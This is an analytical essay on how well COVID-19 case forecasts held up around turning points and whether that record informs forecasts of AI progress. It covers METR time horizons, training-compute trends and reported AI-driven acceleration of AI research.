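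On 24 March 2020 they noted that some forecasts had started to run too high, which they had always expected to happen once growth slowed. They began publishing a second kind of forecast, which matched each country's path to a smoothed version of China's, and by 16 April they preferred it for most countries. For the US, choosing between the two meant judging whether American measures would work as well as China's. On 2 May, when the US total was 1,132,539, the averaged trend implied about 220,000 new cases in the next week and the Chinese path about 83,000.

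Even an updated trend lags behind a turn, as the earlier example of a country with 1,000 cases a day shows. Its reported cases double every three days until day 9 and then fall by about 5% a day. The table compares two seven-day forecasts. One assumes cases will change by the same factor over the next week as over the last one, and the other assumes they will stay at their current level.

| Forecast made on | For | Last week's trend | No change | Reported |
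|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 9 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Day 9 | Day 16 | 40,300 | 8,000 | 5,600 |
| Day 12 | Day 19 | 14,900 | 6,900 | 4,900 |
| Day 16 | Day 23 | 4,000 | 5,600 | 4,000 |

The trend forecast is wrong until its window no longer contains days from before the break. With a shorter window, the forecast recovers faster but is noisier. If each daily count is about 20% off at random, a growth rate calculated from two counts seven days apart gives a week-ahead forecast that is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. With two counts three days apart, the factor is about 1.9. A seven-day gap also compares counts from the same day of the week, so weekend reporting matters less.

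### Beating a forecast of no change

The "no change" column shows the standard baseline for judging forecasting methods. Making that forecast takes no skill, so a method that can't beat it adds nothing.

In *Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19*, Gordeev, Singer and colleagues (2020) tested forecasts for 253 countries and regions. For each day from late February to June 2020, they refitted two models using only the data available on that day. One had a growth rate that decays over time, and the other was an SIR-type model with groups for the exposed and the dead. They compared both with a no-change forecast, which repeated the latest cumulative total. They scored forecasts by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual totals, which can be converted into a typical ratio between the two.

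| Period | Typical error, 7 days ahead | Typical error, 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 3.7 times | about 150 times |
| Mid to late March | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |
| End of the test | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

Both models beat the no-change forecast for most of the period. Gordeev and colleagues attribute the falling errors to the growing amount of data, but that is probably only part of the reason, because the no-change forecast's error fell too. A total that grows by a tenth in a week is easier to predict than one that triples, whatever the method. In regions with very few cases, the SIR-type model did worse than the no-change forecast, and it became clearly better only after about 1,000 cases.

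Lynch and Gore (2021), in *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset*, tested seven methods on Virginia's case totals from 7 March to 22 April 2020, one, three and seven days ahead. A moving-average method, which weights the last few days equally, did best overall. Its median error for the whole state a week ahead was 105 cases when it used all earlier days, compared with 325 for a method that projected the current growth rate. They conclude that exponential growth was not the best description once the public knew about the virus. But the growth-rate method used the noisiest measure of growth, a single day's change. The median county error was often below one case, so many counties had hardly any cases to forecast.

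### Millions of forecasts for the United States

The largest test of case forecasting comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in a common format. The CDC posted a combined version of these forecasts on its website. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored about 9.7 million of the Hub's case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead.

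They used the weighted interval score, where lower is better. For a single 95% interval, the score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose 7,000 cases are reported. A forecast of 4,000 to 6,000 scores 2,000 + 40 × 1,000 = 42,000, and a forecast of 2,000 to 10,000 scores 8,000. If 5,000 cases are reported instead, the narrow forecast scores better, with 2,000 against 8,000. The full score averages the scores for several intervals and the error of the central estimate.

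The Hub's baseline predicted that next month's weekly cases would equal last week's, with an interval based on how much cases had changed from week to week in the past. Only 7 of 22 teams beat it for the states, and 11 did nationally. (The paper's abstract says that most case forecasts beat the baseline, which is hard to square with these figures.)

The forecasts were worst when cases were changing fastest. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Teams generally predicted too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Forecasts of a rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be the peak. A lagging trend produces this pattern, as in the worked example, and the pattern appeared in complex models as well as simple ones. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological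 Models* had already found that the Hub's models missed the abrupt changes of early July and mid-November 2020.

The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams when cases were rising and when they were falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to the baseline's wider intervals. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

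One reason is that only three of the 26 models Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Forecasts of deaths did better, with most teams beating the baseline. Deaths follow cases by weeks, so forecasters could use a rise or fall in cases to predict one in deaths, but they had no comparable early signal for cases.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) scored models more simply, by the average percentage error of their central estimates four weeks ahead. About two thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change, and a third failed to beat a straight line through the previous two weeks. For a typical model, the error grew from just under 25% one week ahead to about 50% four weeks ahead.

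The team that appeared to win in that study had an error of only 5%, but it had forecast for a short period in which cases never changed direction, and then stopped taking part. In Lopez and colleagues' study, too, the best team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Anyone ranking forecasters has to check whether they all faced the same turning points.

### Averaging several models

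An ensemble forecast is the average or median of several models' forecasts. Lopez and colleagues found that the Hub's ensemble beat the baseline in every phase of the epidemic, though it was overconfident. Chharia and colleagues found that ensembles were not significantly better than simple baselines. The results probably differ because Chharia and colleagues measured percentage error, which ignores the forecast's interval, and much of an ensemble's advantage comes from its interval. An ensemble's interval widens when its models disagree.

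In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) recombined models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub in every possible way, for five countries between March 2021 and March 2022. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the no-change forecast. Most of the gain came from going from two models to four. Choosing the models that had scored best over the previous four weeks gave no clear advantage. That makes sense around a turning point, because the models that did best recently may be the ones that suit the phase that is ending.

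Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 predictions they had made for the Australian government between July 2020 and December 2022. The ensemble of up to four models consistently beat its members, but the ensemble and its members all did worst around epidemic peaks. Every week, the teams reviewed one another's forecasts and left out any model that reacted too strongly to the latest, still incomplete counts, whereas a fully automatic method would have kept it in.

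Forecasters have become better at stating their uncertainty. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, flu admissions were again hardest to predict around the peak, but the 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes over the season. Flu comes back every winter, so its forecasters had a record of earlier peaks, which nobody had for COVID-19 in March 2020. In place of such a record, *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* compares a new outbreak with a library of simulated ones. Applied to early American case data, the method gave wide intervals that often contained the later counts.

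*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes a system that writes and tests programs, including forecasting models. In a retrospective test, its best models outscored the Hub's ensemble on COVID-19 hospital admissions. That test also came after several years of COVID-19 data, so it doesn't show how well such a system would forecast the first turning point of a new epidemic.

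### Scenarios

*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* repeats a common view among epidemiologists that forecasts get worse quickly beyond about a month, partly because people may change their contacts. For longer horizons, modellers usually publish scenarios. These can include a turning point that no trend in the data could reveal, as long as the modeller can say what would cause it.

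Scenarios can also improve short-term forecasts. Columbia University submitted forecasts to the US Hub for low, moderate and high transmission, plus one based on the scenario the team found most plausible given the policies planned for the coming weeks. That last forecast was one of only six team forecasts that beat the baseline both nationally and for the states. It was also one of the three that allowed behaviour to change. The other two are not among the six, so allowing for behaviour change isn't enough unless the modeller also judges the change roughly right.

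Scenarios can be checked even when none of them came true exactly, because a worst case should be higher than the actual number and a best case lower. Nadella and colleagues reviewed 35 predictions of deaths in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Of the 12 that assumed no interventions, 11 were too high, as expected of a worst case. But 4 of the 7 that assumed every intervention were also too high, so those models must have overestimated the spread. One worst case for COVID-19 in Italy was too low, at 50,562 cases by 31 May 2020, when the country had over 230,000.

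A set of scenarios can easily pass this check if they are far enough apart. The actual number of deaths will almost always fall between a best case of 1,000 and a worst case of a million, but that range doesn't help anyone plan. Giving probabilities for the conditions, as suggested earlier, makes the set more useful, and so does naming the most likely scenario, as the Columbia team did.

### Choosing a horizon, an interval and a stopping date

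For COVID-19 in early 2020, a simple trend was good enough for forecasts up to about a week to ten days ahead, and it made little difference whether the trend was exponential or quadratic. For forecasts two to four weeks ahead, an average of at least four models is the better choice. Beyond a month, a forecaster should publish scenarios.

The forecast interval shouldn't be based only on how well the line fits, since the fit looks best just before a turn. Past forecast errors are a better guide, but if they all come from weeks of steady growth, they will make the interval too narrow. For dates beyond the detection delay, the interval should include the possibility that growth has already stopped. In the worked example, an interval published on day 0 for day 14 would have to cover both the old trend and the path after an effective measure, so its upper end would be at least four times its lower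 end.

Refitting every day takes almost no effort, and a window of about a week is a reasonable compromise between noise and delay. The old forecasts are worth keeping because the first sign of a turn is usually that the counts fall below them. Castle and colleagues suggested using their extrapolations this way to see whether policies were working. Their method for dating a peak needs at least three days of case data after the peak. On 16 April 2020 it first showed a peak in British cases, and on 2 May it dated that peak to 10 April.

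A forecaster can also decide in advance to use the trend only for dates up to about a week after a government announces a strong measure. Without an announcement, three or more days in a row with counts below the interval are a good reason to stop using the trend. A forecast of no change is then safer until a full week of counts has come in after the break. On day 12 of the example, the no-change forecast was about 40% too high, while the trend refitted to the last week was three times too high.

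## Is AI today like COVID-19 in February 2020?

People who compare AI with the early pandemic usually mean that a steep trend is already visible, that most people are ignoring it, and that life will soon change abruptly. Their critics usually answer that the virus's exponential growth ended. Both sides rely on a few weeks of 2020 and tend to simplify what happened then.

### Continuing the line

The statistician Jacob Steinhardt teaches the case in a forecasting course. His lecture *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* defines a zeroth-order forecast as one that assumes things will stay as they are, and a first-order forecast as one that continues the recent trend. Assuming no change works well for many everyday questions. For instance, the best guess for how long your homework will take is how long the last few assignments took. In February 2020 it worked badly. Steinhardt thinks most people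 would have said, if asked, that cases would rise, but they pictured the end of March looking like the middle of February. Extending a line through the case counts would have given them a better idea of the state of the hospitals.

The result of extending a straight line depends on the data and the scale. A line through the UK's counts from 15 to 25 February, on an ordinary scale, adds 0.002 cases per million people a day, or about one more case a week in the whole country. The UK had thousands of cases by late March. A line on a log plot does much better from the end of February to mid-March, though Steinhardt notes that it fits poorly in the weeks before. A trend line through the number of free intensive care beds in late February would have shown almost no change.

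The world total would have misled a forecaster too. In mid-February nearly all known cases were in China, where growth was already slowing. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected the outbreak to fade. To expect a pandemic, a forecaster had to judge that containment would fail in other countries and that the virus would spread there as it had in Wuhan. A forecaster could estimate the speed of growth from the early Chinese counts, but needed some knowledge of how the virus spreads to make that judgement.

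Steinhardt also uses COVID-19 to show how a first-order forecast breaks down. If cases kept doubling every 4.5 days, starting from a few hundred, everyone in the world would be infected within four months. The arithmetic is right, since going from 300 cases to 7.8 billion takes 24.6 doublings, or 111 days. The starting number matters little, since 100 cases gives 118 days and 1,000 gives 103. The doubling time matters more, and cutting it to 3 days shortens the time from 300 cases to 74 days.

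The line was far off long before then. Hubei alone had 444 confirmed cases on 22 January, and doubling every 4.5 days from there gives about 13 million by 29 March. The worldwide total on that date was 657,140 confirmed cases.

### Was it saturation?

Steinhardt calls this a saturation effect, meaning that "countervailing forces" limit fast growth. Lockdowns and fear fit that definition. But most readers will take "saturation" to mean that a quantity is nearing its limit, and infections were not near theirs in the spring of 2020, when around 95% of Spaniards and Belgians had still not caught the virus.

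The label affects where a forecaster looks for the end of a trend. Steinhardt suggests looking at hard limits. Tesla's revenue, for example, grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035, so the growth has to slow before then. For COVID-19 the hard limit was the world's population, which the exponential would have reached in four months, but Italy's case count fell below its exponential after about three weeks. A forecaster who watched for government decisions would have come closer to predicting when the trend ended.

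Another example in Steinhardt's lecture better explains why the growth ended. He points out that continuing the trend in cases contradicted the assumption that the number of lockdowns would stay the same, and that the case forecast turned out to be correct. It was correct only for a while, because rising cases led governments to impose lockdowns, which then helped to end the rise. This process, in which growth changes what people do, is different from running out of people to infect.

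COVID-19 cases came in waves and fell between them, and the first wave peaked when hardly anyone was immune. Writers on both sides of the AI debate have missed this. Coogan's *AI Is Not Covid* objects to the analogy on the grounds that infections followed a logistic curve, growing exponentially from 2020 to about 2022 and then levelling off as the virus ran out of people to infect. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the opposite camp, also describes an epidemic as growing exponentially until most people have been infected.

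### The argument from neglect

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made this comparison in a September 2025 blog post. Commentators calling AI a bubble reminded him of the politicians and journalists who treated a pandemic as a remote possibility when the trend already pointed to one. He cited the evaluation group METR, which had found that models' time horizon was doubling about every seven months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. He also cited GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, where the best model had nearly matched the professionals. Extending the trend, he expected models to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. That forecast held up, and models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a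 day or more.

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) brought the comparison to a far larger audience in February 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, asks readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas. About three weeks later, he says, everything had changed. He thinks we are now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

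Most of his evidence is personal. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to find it built and tested, usually without needing corrections. He also mentions a managing partner at a law firm who uses AI for hours every day, and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The longer original, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), also cites METR's doubling times. By X's count, the essay had 73 million views within two days.

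These essays treat three independent claims as one: that people underestimate exponential growth, that this particular growth will continue, and that its effects will arrive suddenly. People can underestimate growth that stops next month, and growth can continue for years while daily life changes slowly.

### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

The COVID-19 record supports this claim well. Expert forecasts from March and April 2020 were mostly too low, and even the UK's advisers, who knew the epidemic was growing exponentially, told ministers it was doubling at about half the actual rate.

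Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, argues against the analogy in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, writing that the virus "didn't need a 5,000-word essay" to convince people it was real. That was true in April 2020 but not in February, when convincing people took more than an essay. The philosopher Will MacAskill's version of the analogy, retold in *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, is about that earlier period. People who extended the growth in Wuhan expected millions of infections, while newspapers reported that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China and that it was too soon to be alarmed.

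A weakness of such stories is that people remember the warnings that came true. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests that people who fail to imagine exponential growth may also avoid remembering that they failed. He recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happened. This also reveals when people extrapolated too far, like the doctors whose exponential forecast of intensive care patients in Lombardy was about nine times too high.

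*Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) cites a review of 26 predictions that Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had made. The review found that all but one were wrong. Bregman contrasts Zitron with Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would be browsing the web and hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots. Two people are a very small sample, and Bregman chose them knowing how their predictions had turned out. Still, forecasters who extended the trend have clearly done better on AI capabilities so far. COVID-19 forecasts were also usually too low while a wave was growing, but they were too high once it was shrinking. AI capabilities have not yet had a comparable downturn.

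It is less clear that the public was still ignoring AI in 2026. Shumer himself writes that investors had just wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in a week.

### Will this growth continue?

The virus spread through contact between people, while AI improves because companies spend money on chips, data and research. The growth in COVID-19 cases and its break in March 2020 are therefore not evidence of whether AI progress will slow.

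Pavón fairly criticizes Shumer for projecting the trend forward without discussing shortages of data, diminishing returns on computing power or the limits of current designs. Shumer tells readers that if AI "kind of works" on a task today, they can be almost certain it will do the task nearly perfectly in six months. Four hours of unattended programming are good evidence of what models could do in February 2026, but a single observation can't show how fast they were improving. Pavón adds that a founder who tests these tools for a living is about the least representative user.

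Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, makes a similar criticism of the data in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He points out that Shumer gives no figures for errors, and that METR's measure counts a task length as reached when a model succeeds half the time, on coding tasks only. A model with an independent 50% chance of completing each step of a five-step job would complete the whole job only about 3% of the time, so somebody has to check its work. But a time horizon at a fixed success rate can still show a trend, just as a case count that misses nine infections in ten can still show the doubling time. Marcus also concedes that something had recently changed and that users could now leave the newest systems to work alone more often.

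First-hand accounts can also be useful early evidence. In January 2020, Wuhan's official case count stayed at 41 while its hospitals filled up, and a doctor's account of the wards would have been more informative than the count. Shumer's account is evidence of this kind, but he sells AI tools, so readers have reason to discount it. His essay was written with AI and convinced many people, which is a sign that AI can help write a persuasive essay. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, argued that it was also a sign of how disruptive AI would be, but one persuasive essay is weak evidence for that much larger claim.

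The standard objection to extrapolation is that every exponential eventually flattens. Astral Codex Ten agrees, but replies that the flattening need not begin when the forecast is made. For years the United Nations wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that AI progress was close to a plateau. According to FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), on the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential. This failure is unsurprising because, as the epidemic fits showed, the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

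Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for forecasters who know nothing about the causes of a trend. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted for a time t, the chance that it lasts at least a further time s is t/(t + s). If the current era of AI began in 2019, t is seven years, so the median remaining duration is another seven years and the chance of a break within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

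On 8 March 2020 Italy had 17 days of exponential data. The rule gives a median of 17 more days and a 29% chance of a break within a week. Growth did slow within about a week. An event with a 29% chance doesn't discredit the rule by happening, but anyone who knew about the local lockdowns of late February and the national one of 9 March could have made a better forecast without it. Astral Codex Ten agrees that understanding the process beats the rule, and gives an epidemic as an example. It says a forecaster can predict one from how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it. But this treats the speed of spread as fixed, and people changed it in March 2020.

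Alarm also affects AI differently from the virus. People who were frightened of the virus stayed at home, which slowed its spread. Shumer advises his readers to pay for the best AI models and practise with them for an hour a day, which would give AI companies more money to build the next ones. Alarm could also lead governments to restrict AI, and Chilson and Frazier (2026) worry that it will in *Something big is happening in AI, but…*, a reply to Shumer. They accept that AI can now do long and complex tasks quickly, but object that a pandemic framing makes people defensive and pushes legislators to clamp down. Their objection is about the effects of the comparison and has no bearing on whether the trend will continue.

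### Will the effects arrive suddenly?

The pandemic's history seems to support this claim most vividly, since the world did change in about three weeks. But the virus had reached few people by then, even in Italy. Most people's lives changed because governments closed things and people stayed home, all at about the same time. Smooth growth had this sudden effect largely because it was about to exceed the fixed number of hospital beds. London's intensive care wards were only three doublings from full when most of their beds were still free.

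Nicolle Weeks, who writes about AI at work, makes this the main objection to Shumer. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks accepts that AI capabilities are growing fast and measurably, but argues that the pandemic forced everyone to respond at once, while firms adopt technology at their own pace. Morgan Stanley took about two years to bring an AI assistant from pilot to thousands of financial advisers, and electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing. In a 2026 survey of chief executives by the consultancy PwC, 56% of companies investing in AI reported no return, and only 12% reported both higher revenue and lower costs.

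Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why models that could complete hour-long tasks about half the time were having so little visible effect on the economy. Part of the answer is that the tests leave out some of what real jobs involve. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are all self-contained and none involve going back and forth with a person, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration.

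A defender of the analogy could reply that adoption lags capability the way confirmed cases lag infections. At Weeks's figure of one doubling every seven months, the length of task a model can handle grows about elevenfold during a two-year rollout. In Europe in March 2020, infections grew about eightfold during the nine days an infection took to show up as a case. Both sets of visible figures reflect an earlier, smaller stage, so today's modest returns are weak evidence of what current models could do once firms had adapted to them.

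The parallel is a good reason not to treat slow adoption as proof that AI is weak, but AI's effects depend on firms' decisions in a way that illness does not. The infections that had built up by March 2020 were certain to put people in hospital within weeks. The delay between an AI capability and its effects isn't fixed, because a firm can leave a capable model unused for years due to liability, regulation, union contracts or habit.

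Shumer largely concedes the point about timing. He writes in the essay that the effects will take time to spread through the economy, and that licensing, liability and institutional inertia will slow adoption in some industries. In an interview two days after the essay appeared (*Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You*, 2026), he said that AI might not affect people today or within a year. He also estimated that models were much better at coding than at law, and that engineers were seeing what everyone else would get about a year later. If so, the effects will reach different jobs in different years, whereas COVID-19 sent people home in the same week.

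Adoption has been fastest where the people who build the models also use them. Bregman reports that AI led about 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26% by August. An AI company has its own models, engineers who know how to use them, and few of the obstacles that Pavón and Weeks describe, so this is close to the fastest case possible. It also shows how quickly work can change once those obstacles are gone. But a hospital or a law firm can't use the record of 2020 to predict when that will happen. A shortage of beds and a government order made the pandemic sudden, and neither essay identifies anything in AI that would force every employer to act at once.

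## What could break a trend in AI progress, and how would it show?

Training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into building a model) and METR's time horizon both have long enough records to examine the way forecasters could have examined the case counts of March 2020. Each looks roughly like a straight line on a log plot over several years. For the lines to stay straight, companies have to keep raising their spending at the same pace, much as people have to keep meeting each other for cases to keep growing at the same rate. The tests also have to keep measuring the same thing, and growth has to be far from any limit.

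### Training compute has already bent once

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. In his lecture *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Steinhardt argued that this growth probably couldn't last more than six or seven years, because a single experiment would by then use the world's entire current hardware budget. In early 2022 he guessed that the trend had four years left.

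Growth in training compute had already slowed. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. On a log plot, that slope is about 30% shallower than the slope for tenfold growth. A forecast that still assumed tenfold growth would be too high by only a factor of two after one year, but by a factor of 32 after five.

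Steinhardt noticed the slowdown but overcorrected. In a footnote he compared two successive record-holders, a model trained with 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP and Google's PaLM, with 2.53 × 10^24, and suggested that growth was now only twofold a year. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released a little over three years after PaLM, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That works out at fivefold growth a year, and a forecast based on twofold growth would have been about twenty times too low. A growth rate estimated from two record-holders is about as unreliable as one estimated from two days of case counts.

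The most likely reason for the slowdown is cost. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, which together give roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute. If chips kept improving at that rate, tenfold growth would require spending to rise almost sevenfold a year. Starting from $1 million, the cost of a run would exceed $13 billion after five years. With 3.5-fold growth it would reach about $500 million, which a large company can afford.

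The trend may bend again, and in AI forecasters can see some bends in advance. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and on current trends the largest will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

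Companies could make up the difference with more chips, but the supply of chips is growing more slowly too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. If that share were 1% today, the largest run would need all of the world's AI compute in under seven years. If it were 5%, that would take a little over four. Epoch AI makes a similar point about whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry because much of the world's compute still belongs to others. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production. AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

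A break in the trend would show earliest in data centre construction, because a site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans one with the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest single site would therefore grow a little over twofold a year, so fivefold yearly growth in training compute would have to come from longer runs or from linking several sites.

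Steinhardt's advice to look for the end of a trend at hard limits makes sense for training compute. The limits only give the latest date the trend could end, since companies may decide well before then that the next run isn't worth the money. Steinhardt also expected many trends to continue at a slower pace instead of flattening like an S-curve, and compute has done that so far.

### How METR gets a time horizon

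The time horizon is an attempt to measure what an AI model can do, rather than the compute that goes into it. METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that estimates the model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, measured in human working time. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. According to Understanding AI, it was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

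The time horizon measures how hard tasks are, and models usually finish them much faster than people do. It is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours and always failed another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

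The speed of the trend depends on which models are included in the fit. METR (2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column below applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
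| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 90 hours |

A long window also lowered the estimated growth rate in Ma's simulated outbreak, but here it does so because it includes the years before growth sped up. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had already pointed this out. Fitting only models from 2024 and 2025 made its forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

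Ajeya Cotra of METR had to choose between these slopes in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of its predecessor from two and a half months earlier. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too conservative, but the 95% interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she could hardly tell from the measurement alone how far off she was.

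Some of the apparent speed-up could come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the new estimates, tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the start of 2025, so the scale would have made progress in those years look fast.

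Growth stayed fast after models had crossed the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling every 102 days, and even the bottom of its interval gives a doubling every 150 days or so. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but the easy stretch can't explain growth that came after it.

### A break in the other direction

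When the real growth of the first wave of COVID-19 changed, it slowed. The clearest change point in AI so far is an acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

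*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR says it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or by 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the case and have to trust METR on the rest.

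A forecaster looking at this index has to work out whether its slope changed or it only jumped once. A trend fitted across a one-off jump looks like faster growth, as happened with COVID-19 cases when countries widened their testing rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), accepts that publicly released models alone could fit a story in which Anthropic's Mythos model was one big step and the pace never changed. That story no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are added. A jump worth one year of progress leaves the index permanently one year ahead of the old trend, while a doubled rate adds another year to its lead every year.

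METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI doing part of the research, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster research labour would have to become for AI to have this effect. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out, so Cotra's rough figure for today is a tenfold speed-up in labour. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

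That argument depends mostly on the squaring step, which assumes equal weights for convenience. Self-reports from people who enjoy their tools are also weak evidence. But the mechanism is plausible, and the early epidemic had nothing like it, since a rise in cases did not make each infected person more infectious. In the generalised-growth equation of Viboud and colleagues, AI that speeds up AI research corresponds to a p above 1, which means the percentage growth rate rises as the total grows. For any such p, the equation reaches infinity on a finite date. Growth like that has to break eventually, but the fitted curve does not show when.

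Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of the new pace implies superintelligence within a year. That extends a rate measured over about twelve months at a single company, and it assumes no bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of the bottleneck analysis. Compute for experiments is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck if the supply of chips keeps growing only 2.5-fold a year.

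### Slowing it on purpose

Government orders helped end the growth in COVID-19 cases in spring 2020. The closest equivalent in AI so far is a much smaller, voluntary delay at Anthropic. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first big stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

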